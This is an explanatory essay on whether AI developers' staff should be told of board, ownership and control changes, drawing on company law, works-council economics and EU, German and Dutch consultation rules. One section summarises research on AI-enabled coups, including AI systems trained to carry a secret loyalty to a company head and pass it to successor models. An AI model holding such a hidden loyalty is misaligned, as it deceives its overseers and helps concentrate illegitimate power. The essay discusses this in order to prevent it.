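# Should staff at AI developers be told about governance and control decisions?

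## Governance and control decisions at AI developers, and what it means to tell staff

Companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sometimes change the people who direct them, the rules those people work under, or the owners who choose them. Employees learn of some changes in advance, others from a note by the chief executive, and others from the news. Company law and labour relations have long dealt with whether, when and in how much detail a company should tell its staff about such changes. The question matters more at AI developers because whoever directs one also decides what it trains, what it releases and when it stops, and because both OpenAI and Anthropic have taken on a legal duty to a public purpose as well as to their investors.

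### Boards, shares and the decisions in question

A company's board is the group of directors who oversee the business and appoint or dismiss its chief executive. Its charter is the founding document that sets, among other things, which classes of shares exist and what the holders of each class can do. Shareholders normally elect the directors, but their votes need not be proportional to the number of shares they own. A voting share lets its holder vote at shareholder meetings, and some companies issue one class with ten votes per share and another with one vote or none. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, which is enough to win every ordinary ballot. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class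 of stock, according to figures cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Governance decisions determine who directs the company and by what rules, such as appointing directors, removing a chief executive or amending the charter. The OpenAI Foundation announced one such decision when David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, joined OpenAI's two boards.

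A control decision moves the power to elect a company's board or to settle shareholder votes. For example, when Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026, the final say over who directed xAI passed from xAI's shareholders to SpaceX. Lawyers call this a change of control. It can result from a merger, the sale of a large block of shares, or a new class of stock with extra votes.

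Governance and control decisions are distinct from product decisions (which model to release, at what price), safety decisions (whether a model has passed its tests, whether to halt a training run) and employment decisions (whom to hire, what to pay, whom to let go). A single day's news can include both governance and employment matters. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that in August 2026 Hassabis gave up the top executive post at Google's AI unit and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to co-found a new company. Dean's departure was an employment matter. Hassabis's move changed who directs the developer, so it was a governance decision, even though Google DeepMind is part of a larger company and such a change needs no shareholder vote.

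The distinction matters because governance and control decisions determine who makes all the others. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. A new board or owner leaves technical control unchanged but may replace all of those people.

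A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." This legal form does not by itself change who elects the directors, and it gives employees no right to hear about the board's plans.

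### Who holds control at four developers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time. It has this power as a minority shareholder. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the stock, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Most directors sit on both boards, but Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee, sits on the Foundation's board and is only a non-voting observer on the Group's.

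Three groups share the votes at Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a single special share, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold another single share through a joint company, which gives them 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders have the other 49.9%. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportion as the public's, and that their share lapses once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A few weeks before the listing, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that neither the trust's own agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, so outsiders had to guess how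 shareholders might dissolve the trust.

Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so whoever controls Alphabet controls it. Alphabet's Class B shares have ten votes each, its Class A shares have one and its Class C shares have none. At the end of 2025, the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held about 52.7% of all votes through their Class B stock, according to Alphabet's annual report. The company pays its staff partly in Class C shares, which make employees part-owners but give them no votes. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run Google DeepMind's daily operations since August 2026 and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai; Demis Hassabis became the unit's chairman.

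xAI no longer exists as a company of its own. Musk said in May 2026 that he would dissolve it into SpaceX, as reported in Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026), and the business now goes by SpaceXAI. Control therefore lies with whoever controls SpaceX, and that is Musk, who had 85% of the voting power when the company published its prospectus in May, Fortune (2026) reported. His position does not rest on that percentage alone. In a letter to SpaceX, CII (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of large shareholders, objected that holders of the ten-vote Class B stock would elect 51% of the directors for as long as one such share existed. The February acquisition also has a wrinkle. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company accounts for it as a deal between entities under common control: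 xAI's owner changed, and the person at the top did not.

That owner may soon change again. The boards of SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla formed special committees in October 2026 to explore a merger (Dow, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*). By the end of November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an agreement was possible before the new year (cited in Pritchard, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger*).

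### What staff get, and when they get it

Whether staff should be told about a decision is a question about both what they receive and when. A developer can give them notice (the bare fact of the decision), reasons (the grounds for it), or voice (a chance to influence it, but not a veto). It can do so before the decision, after the decision but before the public hears, or at the same time as the public. A sensible person can favor some of these nine combinations and reject others.

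A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A publicly traded developer has 2,000 employees and the shareholdings described earlier, with its founder owning a tenth of the stock and casting 52.6% of the votes. She wants to sell her shares to a cloud-computing company. The charter lets the extra votes pass to the buyer, so the cloud-computing company would choose the board.

| | Before she signs | After she signs, before the announcement | With the public announcement |
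|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Staff know of the talks, and a leak could reach traders and rival bidders | Staff hear it from the company and not from a reporter | Staff read the press release |
| Reasons | Staff can test her grounds while she can still drop the sale | Staff can start to judge whether to stay under the new owner | Staff get the explanation that the company wrote for investors |
| Voice | Staff can oppose the sale or press for conditions | Staff can influence how the buyer will run the company, but hardly whether it buys | Staff can protest, resign or write to regulators |

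Even when staff are only given notice of a decision, the timing affects both the risk of telling them and how useful the information is to them. If a founder tells all 2,000 staff in March that she is in talks with a buyer, she gives them inside information, which is precise, non-public information that would probably move the share price if known. None of them could lawfully trade on it, and one careless message could drive up the price or frighten off the buyer. If she tells them an hour before the press release in June, the risk is close to nil, but they can do almost nothing with the information.

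Voice varies even more with timing. Before the signature, the safety researchers might persuade her to demand that the buyer keep their power to delay a release, and the buyer, who wants the deal, might accept. Afterwards, they would be asking a new owner for a favour. A company could also limit early disclosure to a staff panel, a small group of employees, elected or appointed, that receives confidential information on behalf of the rest. The panel might hear in March what the other staff hear in June. That lowers the risk of a leak, but it asks most employees to trust colleagues who cannot tell them what they know.

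Some decisions are made in stages. In a merger, the directors first explore a deal, then agree to it, and then usually ask shareholders to approve it. SpaceX's and Tesla's employees could read about the special committees in October, at the same time as the public but before any agreement, so news that arrives "with the public" can still come early. A board appointment may come without such notice. Alphabet's directors, for example, can fill a board vacancy themselves without waiting for the shareholders' annual vote.

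The August reshuffle at Google DeepMind falls in the right-hand column. Hassabis and Pichai both wrote to staff, and Nolan quoted their notes on the day of the announcement. Employees got notice and some reasons at about the same time as the newspapers.

Advance notice has precedent, at least for some recipients. Before Anthropic's listing, its trust had to receive notice of certain actions, including a transfer of the majority of the shares. As loops suggests, this was presumably so that the directors the trust had chosen could block actions the trustees disliked. Employees given the same notice would have no directors to call on.

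### Two positions

One argument for telling staff is that they are better placed than anyone else to check the people in control. In a company with one vote per share, dissatisfied investors can vote out the directors. At Alphabet, Anthropic and SpaceX, the founders can outvote other shareholders, and at OpenAI the Foundation alone picks the board. Anthropic warned buyers of its public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Directors depend on management for much of what they know. Staff run the tests, read the results, and see whether the company keeps its public promises under deadline pressure. Many are also expensive to replace, which gives a board some reason to listen to them. On this view, staff cannot act as a check if they learn of a new owner only after the papers are signed.

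Rosenbacke and colleagues partly support this argument. They want developers to publish who holds each power, and point out that this reveals governance arrangements rather than technical capabilities, so a company that discloses first gives little away to rivals. But they also insist that the ability to warn is not control. Of their four conditions, early notice gives employees information and time but no authority, and employees who depend on the company for salary and shares are not obviously independent of it.

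Defenders of confidentiality argue that control is a matter for directors and owners, who need privacy to act. Directors have legal duties and can be held to account. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board describes its task as representing the shareholders as a whole, and every director faces election each year and can be removed with or without cause. Employees who lobby against a merger are not accountable for their advice, and their own jobs and stock are at stake. A board considering whether to dismiss a chief executive needs to talk frankly before the executive's allies organise. A buyer who reads about the talks in the newspaper may walk away. Share prices also react. Alphabet's shares fell around 5% on the August news, though that news included Dean's exit as well as Hassabis's move, and no one can say how much of the fall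 each caused. These defenders add that where the public interest needs protection, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the Foundation and the trust to provide it, each with a power over the board that no employee has.

Keeping governance decisions confidential and telling staff about them are often compatible aims. A director who insists on silence during negotiations loses little by explaining the deal to staff once both sides have signed, and an employee who wants a check on those in control does not need to hear about every candidate for a board seat. The disagreement is about decisions that are not yet final, when telling staff could still change the decision and a leak could still wreck it.

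## How informed staff could act as a safety check

Staff can act as a safety check on a decision such as a merger or a new board only if they learn of it, see how it affects safety, judge it to be bad, act, and change the outcome. If any of these steps fails, a developer that told its staff has accepted the risk of a leak without gaining any safety.

### From the news to the outcome

In the earlier hypothetical, a founder who casts 52.6% of her company's votes wants to sell her shares to a cloud-computing company. Her 2,000 employees will learn of the sale in time only if someone who knows about the talks tells them before she signs.

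Staff who know only that their company is being sold can tell little about the effect on safety, since the buyer might keep every commitment or drop them all. Suppose the safety team's power to delay a release comes from a board resolution, which a new board could repeal at its first meeting. The sale contract doesn't mention the resolution, but the team doesn't know this, and the lawyers drafting the contract may not know that the team depends on it. Only someone who knows both facts can see the problem. Staff therefore need to know why a sale is happening and on what terms, and it helps to tell people from more than one department.

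An employee who sees all this may still approve. A researcher might think that keeping the company ahead of a more reckless rival with the buyer's money justifies a weaker veto, while a colleague who reads the same contract might disagree.

Staff who object need someone to take their objections to and some confidence that they will keep their jobs. The founder must also need something from them. If she is selling the company and the buyer is paying largely for a group of researchers, the buyer will lower its offer when they threaten to leave, even though she does not need their votes.

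### Objecting, refusing, resigning and reporting

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, gave the standard names to two ways people respond when an organisation disappoints them. Exit is leaving, and voice is trying to change the organisation from within. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. An employee who objects to a merger uses voice. Refusing an assignment is also voice, but it withholds labour and so has some of the force of exit. Resigning is exit, and reporting to a regulator is voice aimed at an outsider with power over the company.

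Hirschman at first assumed that exit generally required no sacrifice unless loyalty held people back, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. He reconsidered after the American protests that followed the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970. People do not always find speaking up a burden, and some staff at a safety-minded company might gladly object to a bad owner.

The threat of exit is unusually strong in this industry. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes constant movement between labs, and notes that departures can interrupt projects, unsettle colleagues and leave companies paying repeatedly to recruit from the same small circle. This gives employers a reason to bargain. In political scientist Gehlbach's game-theoretic version of Hirschman's argument, leaders can prevent exit by choosing a different policy, and members use voice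 to claim part of what that saves. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing a research team would cost the buyer $100 million and keeping the safety team's veto would cost $20 million. Keeping the veto would then save $80 million, and staff included in the negotiations could ask for some of it, perhaps as further safeguards. Gehlbach's model also covers the decision to suppress voice, and a leader who would rather not share the savings can easily suppress it by telling staff nothing until the contract is signed.

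One weakness of resignation as a safety check is that it removes the people who were worried. Brookings' *Researchers united* observes that some lab employees resigned when they found they could not affect their company's direction, and that others will take their place, often with similar ideas. The essay suggests that AI researchers organise instead, and perhaps press for an elected representative on the board.

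Reporting works best when someone has broken a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a company can violate its own safety policy by releasing a model, and clearly put others at risk, without breaking any existing law. Most control decisions can also create risk without being illegal. A founder may lawfully sell her shares to a careless buyer, and a regulator who hears of it may have no grounds to open a case. Internal channels can cover more. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets employees report concerns about the company's AI governance, with the option of anonymity and protection from retaliation, though it is less clear whether this would cover a complaint about a new director.

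The merger can still go ahead even if all of this happens. Public Books' *Listen Closely* criticises Hirschman for assuming that governments and firms would heed what people told them.

### Why staff doubt what they cannot check

A founder who wants to keep her researchers might tell them that the sale is necessary and the safeguards will survive. They have little reason to believe her, because she would say so whether or not it was true. Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, worked out how this kind of distrust harms both sides. A works council is a body that a company's employees elect, with legal rights to information and consultation. Consultation means an exchange of views before a decision is final, without a veto.

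In their model, a company is either doing well or in trouble. Workers can keep to a normal pace, which they prefer, or work fast, which management prefers. If the company is in trouble, it closes unless they work fast. Managers know which situation the company is in, but workers know only how often each occurs. Since managers profit from fast work in good times too, they have a motive to claim trouble every time, and workers learn to ignore the claim. Workers must then choose one pace and keep to it whether or not the company is in trouble.

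Freeman and Lazear give the model in symbols, so the numbers here are invented. Say a job at normal pace is worth 100 to the workers, a job at fast pace 70, and losing the job 20. Good times come 80% of the time. If they always keep to the normal pace, they get 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 on average, against 70 for always working fast. So they hold out, and one time in five the company closes although management was telling the truth. The tipping point is the probability of good times at which both policies are equally attractive:

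p* = (value of fast work − value of leaving) / (value of normal work − value of leaving) = (70 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.625

Above 62.5% the workers hold out, and below it they give in.

Suppose the company earns 60 at normal pace in good times, 80 at fast pace in good times, 20 at fast pace in bad times, and nothing if it closes. If a council can read the accounts and tell its colleagues whether times are good or bad, they speed up only in bad times. The workers' average rises from 84 to 94 and the company's from 48 to 52, a joint gain of 14. This gain comes from the workers' ability to check the company's claim, and doesn't require anyone to become kinder or more trusting.

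Managers do not always gain from opening the accounts. If good times came only half the time, these workers would always work fast without seeing the accounts. With access, they would know when they could slow down, which would be worth 15 to them and cost the company 10. The two sides would gain 5 in total, but the company would keep the accounts closed.

The company may also keep its accounts closed when opening them would earn it more, because management does not know the workers' tipping point. With good times at 80%, disclosure earns the company 4 if the workers would otherwise have held out, and costs it 16 if they would otherwise have worked fast. A company that is 70% sure they would hold out expects to lose 2 by disclosing (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 16), so it stays silent. If the workers then do hold out, the two sides together lose 14. Managers also can't easily disclose only when it suits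 them. If they open the accounts in every bad year, workers can infer that a year without figures is a good one. An AI developer that explains every harmless board appointment would face the same difficulty when it wanted to stay quiet about a troubling one.

Freeman and Lazear find a similar gap in how much power a company will give its council. Some staff influence improves decisions and too much of it paralyses them, so the joint gain rises and then falls as influence grows. The staff's share of it rises all the way. Invented figures again show the result:

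| Council's power | Joint gain | Company keeps | Staff get |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Weak | 110 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Medium | 120 | 78 | 42 |
| Strong | 112 | 61.6 | 50.4 |

The medium council creates the most value, but the company would choose the weak one and the staff would choose the strong one. If the weak council cost 5 to run, the company would keep 78.75, less than the 80 it had without a council, so it would not set one up. Freeman and Lazear conclude that councils generally need a legal mandate. They point to American firms in the 1920s, whose voluntary councils at their peak covered about 10% of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. The firms consulted these councils but did not show them the financial records, and most firms dropped their councils over the following decade.

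The evidence for this gain is weaker than the theory. When Freeman and the political scientist Joel Rogers interviewed managers, several cited workers' responses to possible plant closures as examples of how councils helped the company, and one said councils were more credible than management when delivering bad news. None praised a council for passing on good news. Freeman and Lazear knew of no statistical study showing that information passed through councils raised the joint gain, though they cited a study from Japan that linked effective consultation committees with higher profits.

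Applied to the hypothetical sale, their argument favours letting a panel of a few trusted employees read the contract and the accounts. If the founder says the company cannot pay for next year's chips without the buyer, the panel could tell researchers whether that is true. They might accept a weaker veto if it is and fight if it is not. Without the panel, AI researchers with offers from rivals would be hard to persuade. Raising the value of leaving from 20 to 60 in the example lowers the tipping point from 62.5% to 25%, so they would hold out even if they thought the company was probably in trouble.

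Directors also need information from staff. In another part of the model, workers hide what they know when management could use it against them, and share more once they have some control over how the information is used. A safety researcher who finds a flaw in the company's tests might keep quiet if she expects a new owner to use it to justify cutting her team. Giving her a say in the terms could therefore leave the directors better informed.

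But Freeman and Lazear count only the gains to the company and its workers, and an unsafe model mostly harms other people. A founder and a well-informed staff panel could agree on a sale that made both of them richer and everyone else less safe. Jirjahn and Smith (2017), in *Nonunion Employee Representation*, include effects on wider society in their synthesis of the theory, and those effects matter most for a check on AI developers.

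### Keeping a seizure of power visible

A stronger argument for telling staff concerns cases where the founder is the danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take control of a state. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse. AI systems that replace those people would remove that obstacle. The head of a developer could reserve the strongest systems for a few insiders, or train AI systems to be secretly loyal to him, and each generation of systems could pass that loyalty on to the next.

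So that more people would notice, they propose that developers share what their systems can do, who is using them and with how much computing power, what behaviour the company trained into them, and what safeguards exist. Ideally, all of this would be public. Where publication would endanger national security, enable misuse or expose trade secrets, they say the information should still reach "a significant number of employees", along with officials, legislators from all major parties, and independent experts. They also want staff to keep influence over development even after AI could do their jobs.

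Informed staff could prevent a coup without ever raising an objection, though nobody could count how often this happened. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson said that if a lab told everyone about a planned coup and asked them to keep quiet, the plan would backfire, because employees live in the wider society and talk about remarkable things. A leader who expects this may never begin. *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a related point, that some leaders might contemplate seizing power only if a clear opportunity appeared.

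Which staff are told matters as much as how many. Davidson suggests in the interview that the team shaping a model's final behaviour could give it a secret loyalty, ideally with help from the team that tests for one. Informed sales staff would not notice this, however many there were. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) also worry that power could accumulate undetected inside developers, but they would limit critical information to selected recipients, including cleared staff and government agencies. That group is narrower than the one Davidson and colleagues seem to have in mind, and if the chief executive grants the clearance, the check depends on the person it is meant to restrain.

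Neither work lists board appointments or changes of ownership among the things staff should know, but the same reasoning easily extends to them. An engineer who sees that one project has taken over half the company's computing power might not be concerned unless she also knows that a new share class has just let the project's sponsor replace the board. Sharing governance news is also less dangerous than sharing technical details, because it doesn't help anyone build a weapon. It can move a share price or ruin a deal, but these commercial reasons for secrecy matter less when the concern is a coup.

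The strength of this argument depends on how likely such an attempt is. Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at around 10% but called the number "very made up". He was more confident that chief executives of AI companies face few effective checks in practice.

### How many people to tell

Each additional employee who knows about a decision may raise a problem with it, but may also leak it. Suppose, for illustration, that each informed employee has a 2% chance of spotting and raising a problem and a 0.2% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance that none of n employees raises a problem is 0.98^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^n. Likewise, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998^n.

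| People told | At least one raises it | At least five raise it | At least one leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | almost 0% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 5% | 18% |
| 375 | almost 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

If one warning is enough, a hundred seems a good number of people to inform. Ten would probably miss the problem, while a thousand would add little to the chance of a warning and make a leak likely. The best number in the model is about 127 if a leak does as much harm as a warning does good, about 67 if it does three times as much harm, and about 187 if it does a third as much. This gives some support to a staff panel or a similar limited group, although 67 people is already a large panel.

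One warning is often not enough, because a chief executive can dismiss a single worried researcher as a crank but may find five harder to ignore. With a hundred people informed, the chance of five objections is only 5%. Raising it to 87% requires informing about 375 people, and by then a leak is more likely than not. One person can leak a plan, but it may take dozens to change a merger, so the more objectors it takes to change a decision, the greater the risk of a leak the company must accept.

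Independence is the least realistic assumption, because colleagues read the same memos and discuss them. If the hundred people belong to ten teams and each team forms a single view, there are in effect only ten observers, and the chance of a warning drops from 87% to 18%. Some problems may also be invisible to everyone. If half of all harmful decisions are too obscure for any employee to recognise, and each employee has a 4% chance of raising each of the others, the average is still 2%, but telling a hundred people now gives a 49% chance of a warning and telling a thousand gives 50%. The company would do better to tell a few people with different expertise, such as a lawyer, a security engineer and someone who runs the safety tests.

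People also watch each other before they act. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book on military coups. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so a plotter must make each of them expect the others to comply. One common tactic is to gather the senior officers, announce that everyone has agreed, and treat their silence as agreement. An all-staff meeting could work the same way. If 300 employees would each object to a new owner only if 50 others did, and none of them knows that the others would object too, the founder will hear no objections and may conclude that they consent.

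The same dependence can also help the objectors. When a few respected researchers speak first, others may join who would never have started, and five objections can become three hundred in an afternoon. The independent model doesn't account for this either. So it matters whether staff can talk to one another about what they have learned. If a developer tells 300 people separately and binds each to silence, any of them might leak the information, but they will have very little ability to object together.

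How a panel's members are chosen affects what it can do. Freeman and Lazear calculate how often a randomly chosen council would misrepresent its colleagues. If 70% of staff favour one option, a single representative has a 30% chance of preferring the other, while the chance of a majority preferring it is 22% for a council of three and 16% for a council of five. Extra members barely help when staff are almost evenly split. Elections can also skew a panel, because people with minority views and people who dislike their jobs are the most likely to stand. Freeman and Lazear suggest random selection, as for a jury, but note that elected members may be more able and may try harder to find out what their colleagues want. A panel with a few misfits might even be better at spotting a danger that most people have missed.

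### Whether staff want the safer outcome

The 2% chance of a warning used so far depends on what staff believe. It could be the product of a 25% chance that an employee sees how the decision bears on safety, a 40% chance that she then thinks it bad, and a 20% chance that she then says so. If staff largely share management's outlook and the 40% is only 4%, the product falls to 0.2%. This equals the assumed chance of a leak, so each additional person told would be as likely to leak as to warn.

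There is reason to fear that the lower figure is right, because companies hire people who believe in what they are building, and those who come to doubt it can leave. Staff who own shares, like the founder, can gain from a faster launch or a higher bid. The remark in Brookings that replacements often hold similar ideas to the people who resigned also supports the lower figure, though it is a commentator's judgement and does not measure what staff think. Employees may also use their influence against caution. If a board wanted to remove a chief executive for rushing releases and told staff first, it could find that most of them preferred the chief executive. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how quickly such a preference can lead to a mass letter.

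A useful warning can come from the one employee in a hundred who disagrees with everybody else, provided that someone with authority listens to her, whereas a mass refusal needs something close to a majority. Giving staff early notice of decisions could therefore produce useful warnings for directors even at a company where most staff favour speed. It could not be relied on to stop a founder who had already heard the warning and wanted to go ahead.

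Staff do not need to share a particular view of AI risk to oppose a planned seizure of power. A researcher who thinks safety testing is a waste of time may still refuse to help her employer overthrow a government. But the plan would be hard to recognise early enough, because a new share class or a change of director looks much the same whether it is meant to raise cheaper capital or to help someone seize power.

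## Works councils and the legal right to be consulted

Freeman and Lazear concluded that works councils generally need a legal mandate, and much of Europe has one. Before control of a German or Dutch company changes hands, its managers must notify the works council and explain the reasons for the deal. A Dutch council can go to court if the company rejects its advice. British and American law gives staff much weaker rights, which matters because most leading AI developers are American.

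### The European minimum

The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002) sets minimum requirements for informing and consulting employees in EU countries. Each member state implements the directive through its own legislation, so the details vary. States may apply it either to companies with at least 50 employees or to single establishments with at least 20, according to the European Union's *EU general rules on employee information and consultation*.

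Employers must inform staff representatives about the recent and probable development of the business and its finances. They must inform and consult the representatives about threats to jobs and about decisions likely to substantially change contracts or how people work. A change of control does not appear on this list by name. When a founder sells her shares, the employer remains the same legal entity and nobody's contract changes, so a company could argue that it owes its staff some information but no consultation. That argument fails if the buyer already plans to reorganise the work.

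Employers must give representatives the information early enough for them to study it and prepare. The representatives can then meet management, give an opinion and get a reasoned reply. The two sides should try to agree on changes to work and contracts, but EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, notes that this requirement covers only "decisions within the scope of the employer's powers". Member states set the penalties.

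Article 6 of the directive also protects confidential information. Representatives must not pass on what the company has expressly told them in confidence, even after their term ends, though a state may let them share it with colleagues who are under the same duty. An employer may withhold information if disclosing it would, by objective criteria, seriously harm the company, and the representatives can ask a court or public authority to review that refusal. A council could therefore learn that a sale threatens the safety team's power to delay releases, but be unable to ask the safety team about it.

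A separate law, the European Union's *Directive 2004/25/EC* (2004), covers bids for listed companies. Once a bid is public, the boards of the bidder and the target must inform their staff representatives, or employees directly if there are no representatives. The bidder must set out its plans for the business, its jobs and its locations. The target's board publishes an opinion on the bid and must attach the representatives' opinion on the employment effects if it arrives in time. Shareholders have between two and ten weeks to accept, according to the European Union's summary, so staff have about that long to persuade them.

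Even a sympathetic board might give staff little help, because Article 9 requires the target's board to get shareholders' permission before doing anything that could frustrate a bid, other than looking for a rival bidder. Member states can opt out of this rule. Article 14 leaves national consultation rights intact. The directive applies only to companies governed by a member state's law and listed on a regulated market there, which excludes Alphabet, Anthropic, SpaceX and privately owned European developers.

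### Germany and the sale of Aleph Alpha

The German Works Constitution Act allows employees to elect a works council at any site with at least five permanent staff, but does not require them to. A private agreement on consultation can't prevent staff from setting up a council with its full legal powers, according to *Works Constitution in Germany*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells. In a company with more than 100 permanent employees, the council appoints an economic committee of three to seven people, and management must discuss the company's finances and plans with them.

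Section 106 of the Act has expressly covered takeovers since 2008. If someone is about to acquire control, management must inform the economic committee in good time and hand over the relevant documents, including details of the potential buyer, its intentions for the business and the effects on employees. The duty also applies while several bidders are still competing. Management can hold back only what would endanger trade or business secrets. In companies without an economic committee, the works council receives the information under section 109a.

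German law thus gives a small group early notice of a sale, the reasons for it and a chance to discuss them, but does not let the group delay the sale. If management discloses too little or too late, a conciliation board with members from both sides and a neutral chair can decide what management must disclose. The authorities can also impose a fine of up to €10,000, a negligible sum for a buyer paying hundreds of millions.

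Aleph Alpha, a developer in Heidelberg, is the obvious place to look for these rules in practice. In January 2026 it planned to cut 50 of its 350 jobs, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life. In April the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy it (Mukherjee and Ersen, 2026, Reuters). The companies signed a merger agreement on 16 September, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). Cohere's shareholders will get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* describes the merger as effectively an acquisition.

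Aleph Alpha has around 300 staff left, so it would have to inform an economic committee about the deal if it had a works council. There is no public sign that it has one. In *Aleph Alpha cuts around 50 jobs* (2026), Nemitz writes that the company confirmed the January cuts only after press reports going back to December. He does not mention a council, although a German council would normally negotiate over cuts on that scale. The omission is weak evidence, because neither side has to publicise such talks. Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" when it signed the agreement, but digital sovereignty means a country's independence in technology, not a say for staff. If Aleph Alpha has no works council, nobody there has a right to the information that sections 106 and 109a describe.

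Control can also shift gradually. heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha* reports that before the merger, the Schwarz Group, owner of the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, set out to increase its stake in Aleph Alpha by buying the shares held by Bosch Ventures. The founder, Jonas Andrulis, was still the largest shareholder. Such a purchase can increase an investor's influence without giving it control, and section 106 lists only takeovers that give control.

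### The Dutch right to advise, delay and appeal

The Dutch Works Councils Act requires every business with at least 50 workers to set up a council. Under article 25, management must ask for the council's advice on a proposed decision to transfer control of the business, early enough for the advice to substantially influence the outcome. The request must be in writing and include the reasons for the decision, its likely consequences for staff and what management plans to do about them. A company that rejects the advice must explain why and wait a month before carrying out the decision. During that month the council can appeal under article 26 to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal.

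Article 30 also requires management to ask for the council's advice before the company appoints or dismisses a director who runs the business, but the council cannot delay the decision or appeal against it.

Suppose a Dutch AI developer has 400 employees and an 11-member works council, the standard size for that workforce. The developer's founder owns 70% of the shares and wants to sell them to an American cloud-computing company. The developer's managers negotiate alongside her and will also sign the contract. The sale might go as follows, with invented dates.

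| Date | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The founder and the buyer open talks | Directors and their advisers |
| 1 April | They settle the main terms but sign nothing binding | Directors and their advisers |
| 2 April | Managers ask the council for advice, with written reasons, and notify the trade unions | The 11 council members and a few union officials, in confidence |
| 14 April | The council questions the managers, with help from an outside expert | The expert as well |
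| 1 May | The council advises against the sale unless the buyer keeps the safety team's power to delay releases | No one new |
| 8 May | The company decides to go ahead, sends the council its reasons and announces the deal | All 400 staff and the public |
| 8 June | The waiting month ends, and with it the time to appeal | Everyone |
| 9 June | The founder and the buyer can sign and complete the sale | Everyone |

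A separate Dutch merger code requires the notice to the unions. It also applies to companies with at least 50 employees, and little enforces it beyond public criticism of those who break it. Neither the code nor the Act sets a date for telling the other 389 employees. The Act also sets no date for the request to the council, but the managers would have been too late if they had waited until the founder had signed an unconditional contract.

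In the previous section's invented example, each informed person has a 2% chance of raising a problem and a 0.2% chance of leaking. With those figures, telling 11 people gives a 20% chance of a warning and a 2% chance of a leak. Telling all 400 makes a warning almost certain but raises the chance of a leak to 55%. A real council should have a better than 20% chance of raising a problem, because reviewing the decision is its job and the company pays for the expert.

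In the example, the council objects on 1 May and the company overrules it. The company may still want to bargain, because the council can end the one-month wait early by agreeing to the sale. A buyer in a hurry might promise in the contract to keep the safety team's power, and the founder, who wants her money, might encourage the buyer to do so. Neither has much reason to make concessions if a month's delay does them no harm.

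If no agreement follows, the council can appeal by 8 June. The appeal alone does not extend the waiting period, so the council should also ask for a temporary order that stops the sale while the judges consider the case. The judges decide whether the company could reasonably have reached its decision after weighing the interests involved, not whether they would have made the same choice. A late request, missing information or an unexplained rejection of the advice therefore gives the council a much stronger case than a disagreement about strategy. If the council wins, the judges can order the company to withdraw the decision, reverse its effects or stop carrying it out. But they cannot take away rights that an outsider has already acquired, so the new owner could remain if the sale is completed before the council wins.

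### Where the right stops

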